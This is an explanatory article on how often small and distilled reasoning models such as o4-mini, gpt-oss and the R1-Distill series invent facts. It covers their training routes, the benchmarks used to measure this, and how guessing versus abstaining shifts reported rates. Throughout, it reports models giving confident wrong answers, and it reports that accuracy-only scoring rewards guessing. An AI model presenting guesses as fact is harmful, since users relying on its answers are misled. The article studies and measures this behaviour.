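# Hallucination in small and distilled reasoning models

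## What are small reasoning models, and what counts as a hallucination?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in late 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, which anyone can download. Both companies also released much smaller reasoning models, which cost far less to run. These smaller models score well on competition mathematics and programming, but they often give a wrong name or date when a user asks about a minor politician or the year of an obscure award. Researchers call this a hallucination.

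### Stored knowledge and the reasoning trace

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. DeepSeek trained V3, the model R1 is built on, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), mostly from web pages and e-books. The finished model has no copy of those pages. Without a search engine or a supplied document, anything it produces about a person or an event has to come from its parameters. Most papers call this stored knowledge "parametric knowledge". V3 has 671 billion parameters, while many small reasoning models have between 7 and 32 billion. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) attributes the weak factual scores of o4-mini to its smaller size, since "smaller models have less world knowledge".

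The reasoning trace is the text that the model writes before its final answer. R1 puts it between two markers. In a typical trace, the model restates the problem, tries an approach, writes "wait" and checks an earlier step. A long trace can help a model combine facts or catch an arithmetic error, and it may bring out a fact that a quick reply would have missed. But the trace comes from the same parameters as the answer, so it cannot supply a fact that they lack. OpenAI warns developers in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that traces can also contain invented content. The usual tests grade only the final answer, so they do not count a false statement that appears only in the trace.

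### Three training routes

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups reasoning models by how developers trained them after the initial training on text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own responses, and a program rewards those whose final answer passes an automatic check. Developers use both techniques in sequence, reinforcement learning alone, or fine-tuning alone on reasoning traces from a stronger model.

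Reinforcement learning alone is the easiest to follow in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang and colleagues, sets out the procedure. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 responses. A rule compared each final answer with the known solution, or ran the code against test cases, and gave a reward $r_i$ (with a further reward for putting the trace between its markers). Each response then received a score relative to its group:

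$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right and earn 1, the other 12 earn 0, and all receive the same formatting reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely, while limiting how much the model changes at once. R1-Zero was not shown how to reason. In 10,400 such steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. The traces were also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that training focused so narrowly on reasoning left the model weak at writing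 and open-domain question answering.

R1 itself went through alternating rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The team first fine-tuned the V3 base model on a few thousand readable traces, a step called a cold start, and then applied reinforcement learning much as before. They sampled several responses from the resulting model for each of a large set of prompts and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in total. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, including writing, translation and factual questions, and fine-tuned on the whole collection. A last round of reinforcement learning combined the automatic checks with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) call fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning the dominant recipe for today's reasoning models.

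Distillation skips the reinforcement learning. A smaller "student" model learns by supervised fine-tuning to reproduce reasoning traces generated by a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek took existing models from two other families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and fine-tuned them on the 804,745 examples it had assembled for R1, about three quarters of which are mathematics and code. One of the resulting models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is a Qwen model that reasons in R1's style and retains Qwen's stored knowledge, apart from any changes made by the fine-tuning.

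Distillation is a cheap way to improve small models' reasoning. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), DeepSeek found that distilled models did better than small models trained directly with the same reinforcement learning, and that the two largest distilled models beat OpenAI's o1-mini at coding and mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek tested its distilled models on five benchmarks covering mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. None of them measures recall of obscure facts, so evidence on that has had to come from other researchers.

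### Small does not mean distilled

"Small" describes a model's size relative to its developer's largest model, and "distilled" describes how it was trained. Models are often both, so it is easy to confuse the two when arguing about what causes hallucination. The models below, most of them from the comparison by Yao and colleagues, combine size and training method in different ways.

| Reasoning model | Parameters | Starting model | Training route |
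|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| GLM-4-Z1-9B | 9 billion | Unreleased base model | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671 billion | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Reinforcement learning alone |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 7 billion | MiMo-7B-Base | Reinforcement learning alone |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion | Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation |
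| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70 billion | Llama-3.3-70B | Distillation |
| o4-mini | Unpublished | Unpublished | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning; details unpublished |

The last row needs some care because o4-mini is the model people most often cite for this problem. OpenAI describes it as smaller than o3 but has never given its size. OpenAI said its training used "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought" and described the data sources so broadly that Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquired the data. The most specific statement about the training came in August 2025 with gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models that OpenAI released for download. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) states that OpenAI trained them by a process similar to o4-mini's, with "a supervised fine-tuning stage and a high-compute RL stage". The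 gpt-oss model card's account of this training compares the reinforcement learning to o3's and does not mention distillation.

That omission does little to settle whether o4-mini was distilled. OpenAI does not say who or what wrote the examples for the fine-tuning stage, and if a larger model wrote them, the stage would amount to distillation. But there is no published basis for calling o4-mini a distilled model, and grouping it with the R1-Distill series would hide a difference in training that may affect factual accuracy. OpenAI has since retired o4-mini and names gpt-5-thinking-mini as its successor.

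### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes hallucinations as "false outputs or answers unsubstantiated by evidence". A slightly narrower definition, a false claim that the model presents as fact, is easier to apply. On a short-answer test, this means a wrong answer given when the model could have abstained, for instance by replying "I don't know".

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination differently, by what the model had access to, and separates it from factual error. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, as when a model describes the stock of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the text the user supplied. In the paper's example, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If the user asks where the games took place according to the document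 and the model answers "Paris", it has hallucinated, even though the games were held in Paris. Conversely, a model whose training data stop in September 2023 may name Tokyo as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics. That answer is now false, but Bang and colleagues do not call it a hallucination because it is consistent with the training data.

They make the distinction because abstaining when unsure prevents hallucination without adding knowledge, whereas supplying documents adds knowledge. But applying their definition strictly requires knowing what was in the training data, and no outsider knows that for o4-mini. Their own tests use Wikipedia because they assume most developers train on it. The two definitions should mostly agree on questions with fixed answers that have long been public, but they differ on recent events and on errors that were already in the training data.

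Contradicting a supplied document is a separate failure because the model had the right answer in front of it and did not need stored knowledge. A logical error is different from both. For example, a trace might correctly recall that a chemist was born in March 1912 and won a prize in June 1950, but miscalculate her age at the time as 39. Some classification schemes count logical inconsistency as a kind of hallucination, but Hu and colleagues discuss invented content separately from overlong reasoning and from traces that misrepresent how the model reached its answer. In practice, the distinction can be lost in grading, since a grader who sees only "39" marks it wrong whatever the cause. Yao and colleagues found cases where the final answer did not match the trace before it, and these are also counted as factual errors.

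### SimpleQA, PersonQA and TriviaQA

Most of the evidence comes from three sets of questions. One is SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024 and which has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Paid annotators wrote the questions (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time and that anyone could have found by the end of 2023. The annotator then looked at four responses from OpenAI models, nearly always versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one response was wrong. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first one's answer, and the team dropped it if the two disagreed. A third annotator then answered 1,000 of the remaining questions. The team found faults such as ambiguity or conflicting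 sources in 2.8% of these, and estimated an error rate of about 3% for the whole test.

The annotators selected questions that GPT-4 had answered incorrectly, so a model that gets half of SimpleQA wrong would get fewer than half of ordinary questions wrong. This selection might also have been especially unfair to OpenAI's models, so Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's models, which also did poorly.

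A second language model is given the question, the reference answer and the response, and assigns the response one of three grades. An invented example is the question "In what year did the composer Halvard Brekke finish his second string quartet?", with the reference answer 1931.

- "He finished it in 1931, in Bergen" is correct, because it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
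- "Probably 1934, though I'm not certain" is incorrect. A contradiction counts even when the model hedges it.
- "I don't know when he finished it" is not attempted, as is advice to look it up online.

The hallucination rate is the share of all questions graded incorrect, unless a source uses another denominator. The attempt rate is the share graded either correct or incorrect. Wei and colleagues checked 300 graded responses by hand and disagreed with the grading model on two.

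Later users have kept the three grades but sometimes changed the wording. Under the original rules, a partial answer that doesn't contradict the correct answer, such as "the early 1930s", is graded "not attempted". The grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026) list incomplete answers under "incorrect", so the same response could count as an abstention in one paper and a hallucination in another. This probably makes little difference for most models. It would matter most for a model that tends to give only a year when the question asks for a full date, and dates make up about a third of SimpleQA's answers.

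PersonQA is OpenAI's internal test. OpenAI describes it in one line as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people, and doesn't give the number of questions or any examples. Outsiders therefore cannot rerun it or check its reference answers, so its results are best used for comparing OpenAI's models with each other. For gpt-oss, OpenAI ran both PersonQA and SimpleQA without web browsing and counted every incorrect answer as a hallucination.

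TriviaQA is older and easier. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected about 95,000 questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, such as who wrote the novel *The Eagle Has Landed* (Jack Higgins). Quiz enthusiasts wrote the questions for other people, and nobody filtered them for difficulty against a language model. The original task tested reading comprehension. A program had to find the answer in documents it was given, and was marked correct if its answer matched the reference answer or a listed alias. Yao and colleagues withheld the documents to test stored knowledge instead. They also replaced string matching with a grading model, after noticing that an exact match would have marked "Brunei" wrong because the reference answer was "Abode of Peace", an epithet of Brunei. For both TriviaQA and SimpleQA, they report only the percentage of correct answers, so a drop may mean more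 invented answers, more abstentions or both.

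## How often do small reasoning models make up facts?

Reasoning models did better in the first published comparison. When OpenAI released the SimpleQA test in October 2024, it tested two of its reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, and two of its models that answered without a reasoning trace, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. None of them could browse the web. The smaller model in each pair answered fewer questions correctly. The reasoning models left more questions unattempted than the GPT-4o models did, and OpenAI suggested that they might be using their reasoning "to recognize when they don't know the answer".

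OpenAI raised this as a possibility but did not test it. The models could also have learned to decline from examples in their training data, in which case the trace would contribute little.

### OpenAI's scores in 2025

The *o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, January 2025) reported a similar result on PersonQA. GPT-4o-mini gave wrong answers to 52.4% of the questions, o1-mini to 27.4% and o3-mini to 14.8%. (The card's table lists the first model as GPT-4o-mini, but its text says GPT-4o.) o3-mini also got fewer questions right than GPT-4o-mini, 21.7% against 28.4%, so greater knowledge doesn't explain its lower rate of wrong answers. If both rates count all questions, o3-mini gave no answer to almost two thirds of them. OpenAI added that hallucination needed more work, particularly in fields that its tests did not cover, such as chemistry.

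The table sets these scores beside the ones OpenAI published later that year. All figures are percentages.

| Model | OpenAI's card | PersonQA accuracy | PersonQA hallucination rate | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (no reasoning) | January 2025 | 28.4 | 52.4 | – | – |
| o1-mini | January 2025 | 19.6 | 27.4 | – | – |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 21.7 | 14.8 | – | – |
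| o1 | April 2025 | 47 | 16 | 47 | 44 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 59 | 33 | 49 | 51 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 36 | 48 | 20 | 79 |
| o4-mini | August 2025 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 23.4 | 75.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 29.8 | 49.1 | 16.8 | 78.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 15.5 | 53.2 | 6.7 | 91.4 |

The trend reversed with the release of o3 and o4-mini on April 16, 2025. On PersonQA, o4-mini answered 48% of the questions wrong, three times the rate of o1. On SimpleQA it answered 79% wrong, or about four wrong answers for every right one. It is unclear from the April card whether the models could browse the web in these tests. They probably could not, because the answers to SimpleQA are online, and a model that searched for them should have got far more than half right.

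OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse than o1 and o3 on PersonQA because it is smaller, but had no such explanation for the difference between o1 and o3. o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 (59% against 47%) but also gave about twice as many wrong answers (33% against 16%). OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, so it produces more true ones and more false ones. This effect was small on SimpleQA. OpenAI wrote that finding the cause would take more research.

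Small size can't fully explain o4-mini's wrong answers either. OpenAI left o3-mini out of the April comparison, but o3-mini was also a small model, and in January it had answered only 14.8% of PersonQA questions wrong. o4-mini got more questions right, so it seems to have known more about people, yet it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. The obvious difference is that o4-mini answered most of the questions and o3-mini declined most of them. The comparison is uncertain, though, because OpenAI could have changed the questions or the grading between the two system cards.

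The press soon reported the PersonQA figures. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* credits TechCrunch with reporting them first, and leads with the rise from 16% for o1 to 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) found the rise from o1 to o3 interesting but doubted that it deserved "dozens of headlines". His doubt is reasonable for o3, whose hallucination rate on the public test was only seven points above o1's, but less so for o4-mini, which did far worse than o1 on both tests.

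### The gpt-oss models and a second figure for o4-mini

The gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b models have about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. They are useful to compare because OpenAI describes a single training procedure for both. The smaller model does almost as well in competition mathematics, scoring 92.1% on AIME 2024 against the larger model's 95.8% at the highest reasoning setting and without tools. On SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts, the smaller model answered 6.7% of the questions correctly, less than half the larger model's 16.8%.

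The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, also gave more wrong answers. Its hallucination rate on SimpleQA was 91.4%, compared with 78.2% for the larger model. On PersonQA it was little more than half as accurate as the larger model, but it left more questions unanswered, so its hallucination rate was only slightly higher, at 53.2% compared with 49.1%. Both models did worse than o4-mini on both tests. OpenAI again said it expected this from smaller models, and noted that browsing tends to reduce hallucination.

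The same card has new scores for o4-mini that differ from the April ones. The PersonQA hallucination rate is 36.1% instead of 48%, with accuracy unchanged at about 36%. The SimpleQA rate is 75% instead of 79%, with slightly higher accuracy. OpenAI does not explain the difference. In other cards, it warns that scores for models already in service come from the latest version and may vary, so it may have updated o4-mini in the meantime. A change in the reasoning setting or the grading could also explain the difference.

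Both figures come from OpenAI. People usually quote 48%, but the later figure is only three points above o3's April score on the same test. OpenAI did not publish a new o3 score with it, so it is unclear whether the gap between the two models really narrowed. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was far behind o3's April result in both versions.

### What OpenAI reports now

By July 2026 OpenAI had dropped both tests from the hallucination section of its system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a large model, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. For it, OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It then measured how often a new model made any factual error in the same conversation, and how often it repeated the flagged error.

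Sol made slightly fewer errors than its predecessor GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors much less often. OpenAI also found that larger models tend to do better on factuality, as it did in its 2025 cards. But the new measure differs from the old ones because an ordinary conversation can contain many claims, some of them about text the user supplied, whereas a SimpleQA question asks for one fact from memory. The new measure also favors newer models, because every conversation in the set was chosen because an older model failed on it. That shouldn't much affect comparisons between Sol, Terra and Luna, but it makes progress between generations look larger than it would on a random sample.

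### Small models on AA-Omniscience

Most of the recent public figures for small models come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models from many developers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating, Cameron and Hill-Smith, introduced the company's test of factual recall, which covers business, law, health, science and engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and software. The test's main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. It ranges from −100 to 100, and declining to answer does not lower it.

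Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", but it divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, instead of by all questions. This usually gives a much higher figure than OpenAI's measure. In the original paper, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, which means it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions. Grok 4 had the same accuracy and a hallucination rate of 64%, so it gave wrong answers to about 39%.

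At the launch in November, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, accuracy rose strongly with model size, but larger models were not reliably better at declining to answer rather than hallucinating. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, had a better net score than much larger competitors. Jackson and colleagues grouped Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of its time, because both combined lower accuracy with a low hallucination rate.

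Small models released since then vary even more. In the table below, the share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score, so it has the same denominator as OpenAI's figures. Where only the net score is available, the table gives the lowest share of wrong answers that could produce it.

| Model | Parameters | Right, % of all questions | Wrong, % of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
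| MiniCPM5-2B | 2.6 billion | 8 | 20 | −12 |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 8 billion | 9 | 33 | −25 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning | 9 billion | 16 | 69 | −53 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high setting | 21 billion | – | at least 63 | −63 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | 1.2 billion | – | at least 83 | −83 |

None of the models with a published accuracy gets more than about one question in six right. They differ much more in how often they give a wrong answer. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared MiniCPM5-2B, from the Chinese open-source group OpenBMB, with several other small models. MiniCPM5-2B ties with Qwen3.5 9B on the company's general ability index, with less than a third of the parameters. It answers only half as many questions correctly as Qwen3.5 9B, but gives fewer than a third as many wrong answers, because it attempts just 29% of the questions. Artificial Analysis attributes its score to abstaining,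 since its accuracy is no better than its peers'.

A small model can give far fewer wrong answers while its knowledge stays almost the same. Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B* reproduces developer Liquid AI's comparison of that model with the previous version, LFM2-8B-A1B. Accuracy rose only from 7.3% to 8.7%, but the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from about 86% to 33%. Liquid AI credits reasoning, a larger initial training run and large-scale reinforcement learning together, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from the other two.

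*Faster Reasoning at the Edge* reports a net score of −83 for LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, another Liquid AI model that writes a reasoning trace. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis reported scores between −83 and −89 for three models of similar size that answer without reasoning. These similarly poor scores suggest that reasoning alone is not enough for models of this size to do well.

### Large and small models from the same developer

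Comparing models from one developer removes some but not all of the differences in training, and it requires knowing which models are small. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 56% accuracy on AA-Omniscience and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, run with reasoning, at 54%. That gap is much smaller than the one between the two gpt-oss models on SimpleQA. However, Google does not publish the size of either Gemini model, and Flash may be far larger than the models in the table above. Names such as "mini" and "flash" reflect a model's place in a company's price list and are a poor guide to how much information it has stored.

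Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026. It leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than on the original. Artificial Analysis also keeps part of the test private. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that developers have trained on the public ones.

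In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of all questions. That is much better than the small reasoning models' results on the easier original, mainly because it has far more factual knowledge.

Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates by Artificial Analysis' own measure, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a Liquid AI model with about 1.7 billion parameters, came third at 8%. Artificial Analysis calculates the rate only over questions a model didn't answer correctly, so LFM3-1.7B gave wrong answers to at most about 8% of all questions, fewer than Claude Fable 5.2. If it knows about as much as the other small models, it must have declined to answer more than four fifths of the questions.

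Large models can also hallucinate often. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's largest model of that generation, and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Astra was no less accurate than Sol.

Rates like these come from difficult questions, so they are a poor guide to how often users encounter invented facts. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI had it answer a sample of real ChatGPT conversations and used another model to look for misbehaviour. The GPT-5.6 card describes the rate of fabricated facts in these answers as "very low", but warns that the checking model is less precise for this category. A small model serving the same users would probably do worse, but OpenAI ran this check only on Sol.

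## How do guessing and abstaining change the reported rates?

A small reasoning model can lower its hallucination rate by answering more questions correctly or by abstaining more often, and the rate alone does not show which happened. Suppose two models each answer 20 out of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses at the other 80 and gets them all wrong, so its hallucination rate is 80%. The second guesses wrongly at only 10 and replies "I don't know" to the other 70, so its rate is 10%, even though it answers no more questions correctly than the first.

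### Splitting the rate in two

The hallucination rate is the product of two other figures, the attempt rate and the error rate when answering:

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions}} = \frac{\text{attempted questions}}{\text{all questions}} \times \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{attempted questions}}$$

For the first invented model this is 100% × 80% = 80%, and for the second it is 30% × 33% = 10%. The number of attempted questions cancels, so the equation is true by definition and can't explain why a model answers or errs. It is useful because anyone who knows the shares of right and wrong answers can calculate the other rates.

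The two factors usually move together. A model that abstains on the questions where its confidence is lowest will tend to be right more often on the rest. The first model's error rate when answering is 80% and the second model's is 33%, even though their knowledge is the same. So the error rate when answering is not a clean measure of knowledge either, unless the models attempt about the same share of questions.

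### The PersonQA figures, taken apart

OpenAI published each model's accuracy and hallucination rate on PersonQA. If both are shares of all questions, the remainder is the share the model declined to answer. The last two columns below follow from the first two by subtraction and division. All figures are percentages.

| Model and date of OpenAI's card | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error rate when answering |
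|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, April 2025 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 25 |
| o3, April 2025 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 36 |
| o4-mini, April 2025 | 36 | 48 | 16 | 57 |
| o4-mini, August 2025 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 28.3 | 50 |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 21.7 | 14.8 | 63.5 | 41 |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 29.8 | 49.1 | 21.1 | 62 |
| gpt-oss-20b, August 2025 | 15.5 | 53.2 | 31.3 | 77 |

That reading is an inference. In the April card, OpenAI describes PersonQA as measuring "the model's accuracy on attempted answers", which suggests a different denominator. Accuracy and the hallucination rate can't both be shares of attempted answers, because they would then add up to 100%, and o1's add up to 63%. But accuracy could be a share of attempted answers while the hallucination rate is a share of all questions. In that case, o1 would have attempted 30% of the questions and got 53% of those wrong, o3 would have attempted 80% and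 got 41% wrong, and o4-mini would have attempted 75% and got 64% wrong.

The first reading is more likely. *Why language models hallucinate*, a later OpenAI article (2025), gives o4-mini's accuracy, error and abstention rates on SimpleQA, which add up to 100% of the questions. The accuracy and error rates are almost the same as the "accuracy" and "hallucination rate" in OpenAI's August card, so OpenAI was evidently counting over all questions there. It would be odd to count PersonQA differently in the same table. On either reading, o3 attempted far more questions than o1, and o4-mini was wrong more often than both when it answered.

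On the first reading, o3 answered about 29 more questions per 100 than o1 did, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. These are net differences, so o3 may also have missed some questions that o1 got right.

o3 attempted more questions than o1, which explains roughly 7 to 10 of the 17 points between their hallucination rates. If o1 had attempted 92% of the questions, as o3 did, and still got 25% of its answers wrong, its hallucination rate would have been about 23% instead of 16%. If o3 had attempted only 63%, as o1 did, and still got 36% of its answers wrong, its rate would have been 10 points lower. The extra attempts may explain more of the gap than this, because o1 presumably declined the questions it found hardest, and answering them would probably have raised its error rate above 25%.

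Whether o3 is worse than o1 depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, o1 scores 31 and o3 scores 26. If a wrong answer loses only half a point, o3 leads 42.5 to 39. They tie when the penalty is about 0.7 points. o3 might therefore be a reasonable choice for brainstorming quiz questions, but o1 would be better for checking names for an obituary, where a mistake would do more harm.

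o4-mini does worse than both of them at any penalty, including zero. It attempted fewer questions than o3 but gave 15 more wrong answers per 100, so willingness to answer can't be the reason for that gap. Against o1, it gave 21 more answers, 32 more of them wrong and 11 fewer right. The same one-at-a-time calculation attributes only 5 to 12 of those 32 points to attempts. Most of the gap comes from o4-mini being wrong more often when it answered, which is what one would expect if it has less stored knowledge.

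Most of the change in o4-mini's score between April and August came from attempting fewer questions. Its accuracy hardly changed, but it declined about 12 more questions per 100 and gave about 12 fewer wrong answers. Whatever OpenAI changed, the model appears to have stopped answering some questions it had been getting wrong.

The two gpt-oss models also have similar hallucination rates only because the smaller one declined to answer more often. Of the questions they attempted, the smaller model got 77% wrong and the larger one got 62% wrong.

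Abstaining has less effect on the SimpleQA comparison. In the April card, o3's right and wrong answers add up to 100% of the questions and o4-mini's to 99%. Both models answered nearly every question, so the 28-point gap between their hallucination rates comes from o4-mini being wrong more often when it answers.

### Two small models with similar accuracy

OpenAI used SimpleQA in its article to compare o4-mini with its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini. Their accuracy is nearly the same.

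| Model | Right, % | Wrong, % | Declined, % | Error rate when answering, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 76 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 54 |

Per 100 questions, the newer model gave 51 fewer answers than o4-mini, with 2 fewer right and 49 fewer wrong. If o4-mini had declined 51 more questions at random, its right answers would have fallen from 24 to about 12. The newer model got 22 right, so it must have been fairly good at picking which questions to decline.

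A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first. The order reverses if the scoring deducts more than about 4% of a right answer's credit for each wrong answer, because o4-mini's 2 extra right answers then no longer offset its 49 extra wrong ones. OpenAI argues that ranking by accuracy encourages developers to build models that guess, which is a causal claim that needs separate evidence.

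The comparison has one weakness. These are two different models, and gpt-5-thinking-mini could have different knowledge as well as a different habit of declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran an experiment that largely removes this problem. They gave both models the SimpleQA questions twice, first as written and then with the scoring rule added to each question. Under this rule, only right answers earned credit, and a wrong answer cost no more than an abstention. (They call the newer model GPT-5-mini, its name in OpenAI's interface for developers.)

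| Model and prompt | Right, % | Wrong, % | Declined, % | Error rate when answering, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 57 |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring rule added | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 | 78 |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 79 |
| o4-mini, scoring rule added | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 | 80 |

The scoring rule barely affected o4-mini, which was already answering nearly everything, but GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate almost quadrupled, to within three points of o4-mini's. GPT-5-mini's parameters were the same in both runs, so its stored knowledge can't have changed. Its lower hallucination rate on the plain questions therefore came almost entirely from declining to answer.

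By declining to answer, GPT-5-mini also missed some questions it could have got right. With the rule in place, it gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions, roughly 6 right and 56 wrong. On the plain questions, it had therefore missed about a quarter of the right answers it could give. Many users would accept that to get so many fewer false answers, but accuracy on the plain questions understates how many questions GPT-5-mini can answer correctly. When both models answered nearly everything, it was slightly more accurate than o4-mini.

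### The same model under different instructions

GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate on SimpleQA ranges from about 21% to 77%, depending on a sentence or two in the prompt. Results also vary without a special instruction. OpenAI reported that the model declined 52% of the questions, while Kalai and colleagues found 63%. SimpleQA has enough questions that the sampling margin of error is about 1.5 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the 11-point difference. Differences in the reasoning setting, prompt, grading model or GPT-5-mini version could have contributed.

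Telling models to abstain when unsure also has a large effect. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models without search, including o4-mini, gpt-oss-20b and three of the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their standard prompt told models to answer "only when you are sure of it" and otherwise reply "I don't know". With this prompt, GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer more than 80% of the questions. That would have left few answers to measure, so Zhao and colleagues dropped the instruction for those two models and kept it for the other 12.

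This was a sensible choice for their purpose of comparing each model with itself at different lengths of reasoning. They found that most of the changes there also come from how often the model attempts an answer. But their figures are unsuitable for ranking GPT-5 mini against o4-mini, because only one of the two had instructions to abstain when unsure. They report this in a footnote, which a reader who saw only their charts could easily miss.

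### Other denominators

Artificial Analysis calculates its "hallucination rate" only over the questions that a model didn't answer correctly. Its test has four grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. With $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ as the number of questions in each, *AA-Omniscience* gives the definition as

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The formula estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to produce the right one, where it could have declined or given a partial answer. Artificial Analysis has kept the definition in the current version of the test. To convert its figure to a share of all questions, one multiplies by the share that the model did not answer correctly:

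$$\frac{i}{c + p + i + a} = \text{hallucination rate} \times (1 - \text{accuracy})$$

The next table shows rates for four models, calculated with three different denominators. The last column leaves out partially correct answers, so it gives the share of wrong answers among those the grader marked right or wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 was tested on the harder October 2026 version of the test and the others on the original, but the rates are calculated the same way. All figures are percentages.

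| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum setting | 79 | 12 | 57 | 13 |
| GPT-5, high setting | 39 | 49 | 81 | 56 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 26 | 58 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8 | 20 | 22 | 71 |

Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is 12% of all questions, 13% of the questions it attempted, or 57% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. That last group is only a fifth of all questions, but a reader who sees "57%" could easily conclude that more than half of the model's answers are false.

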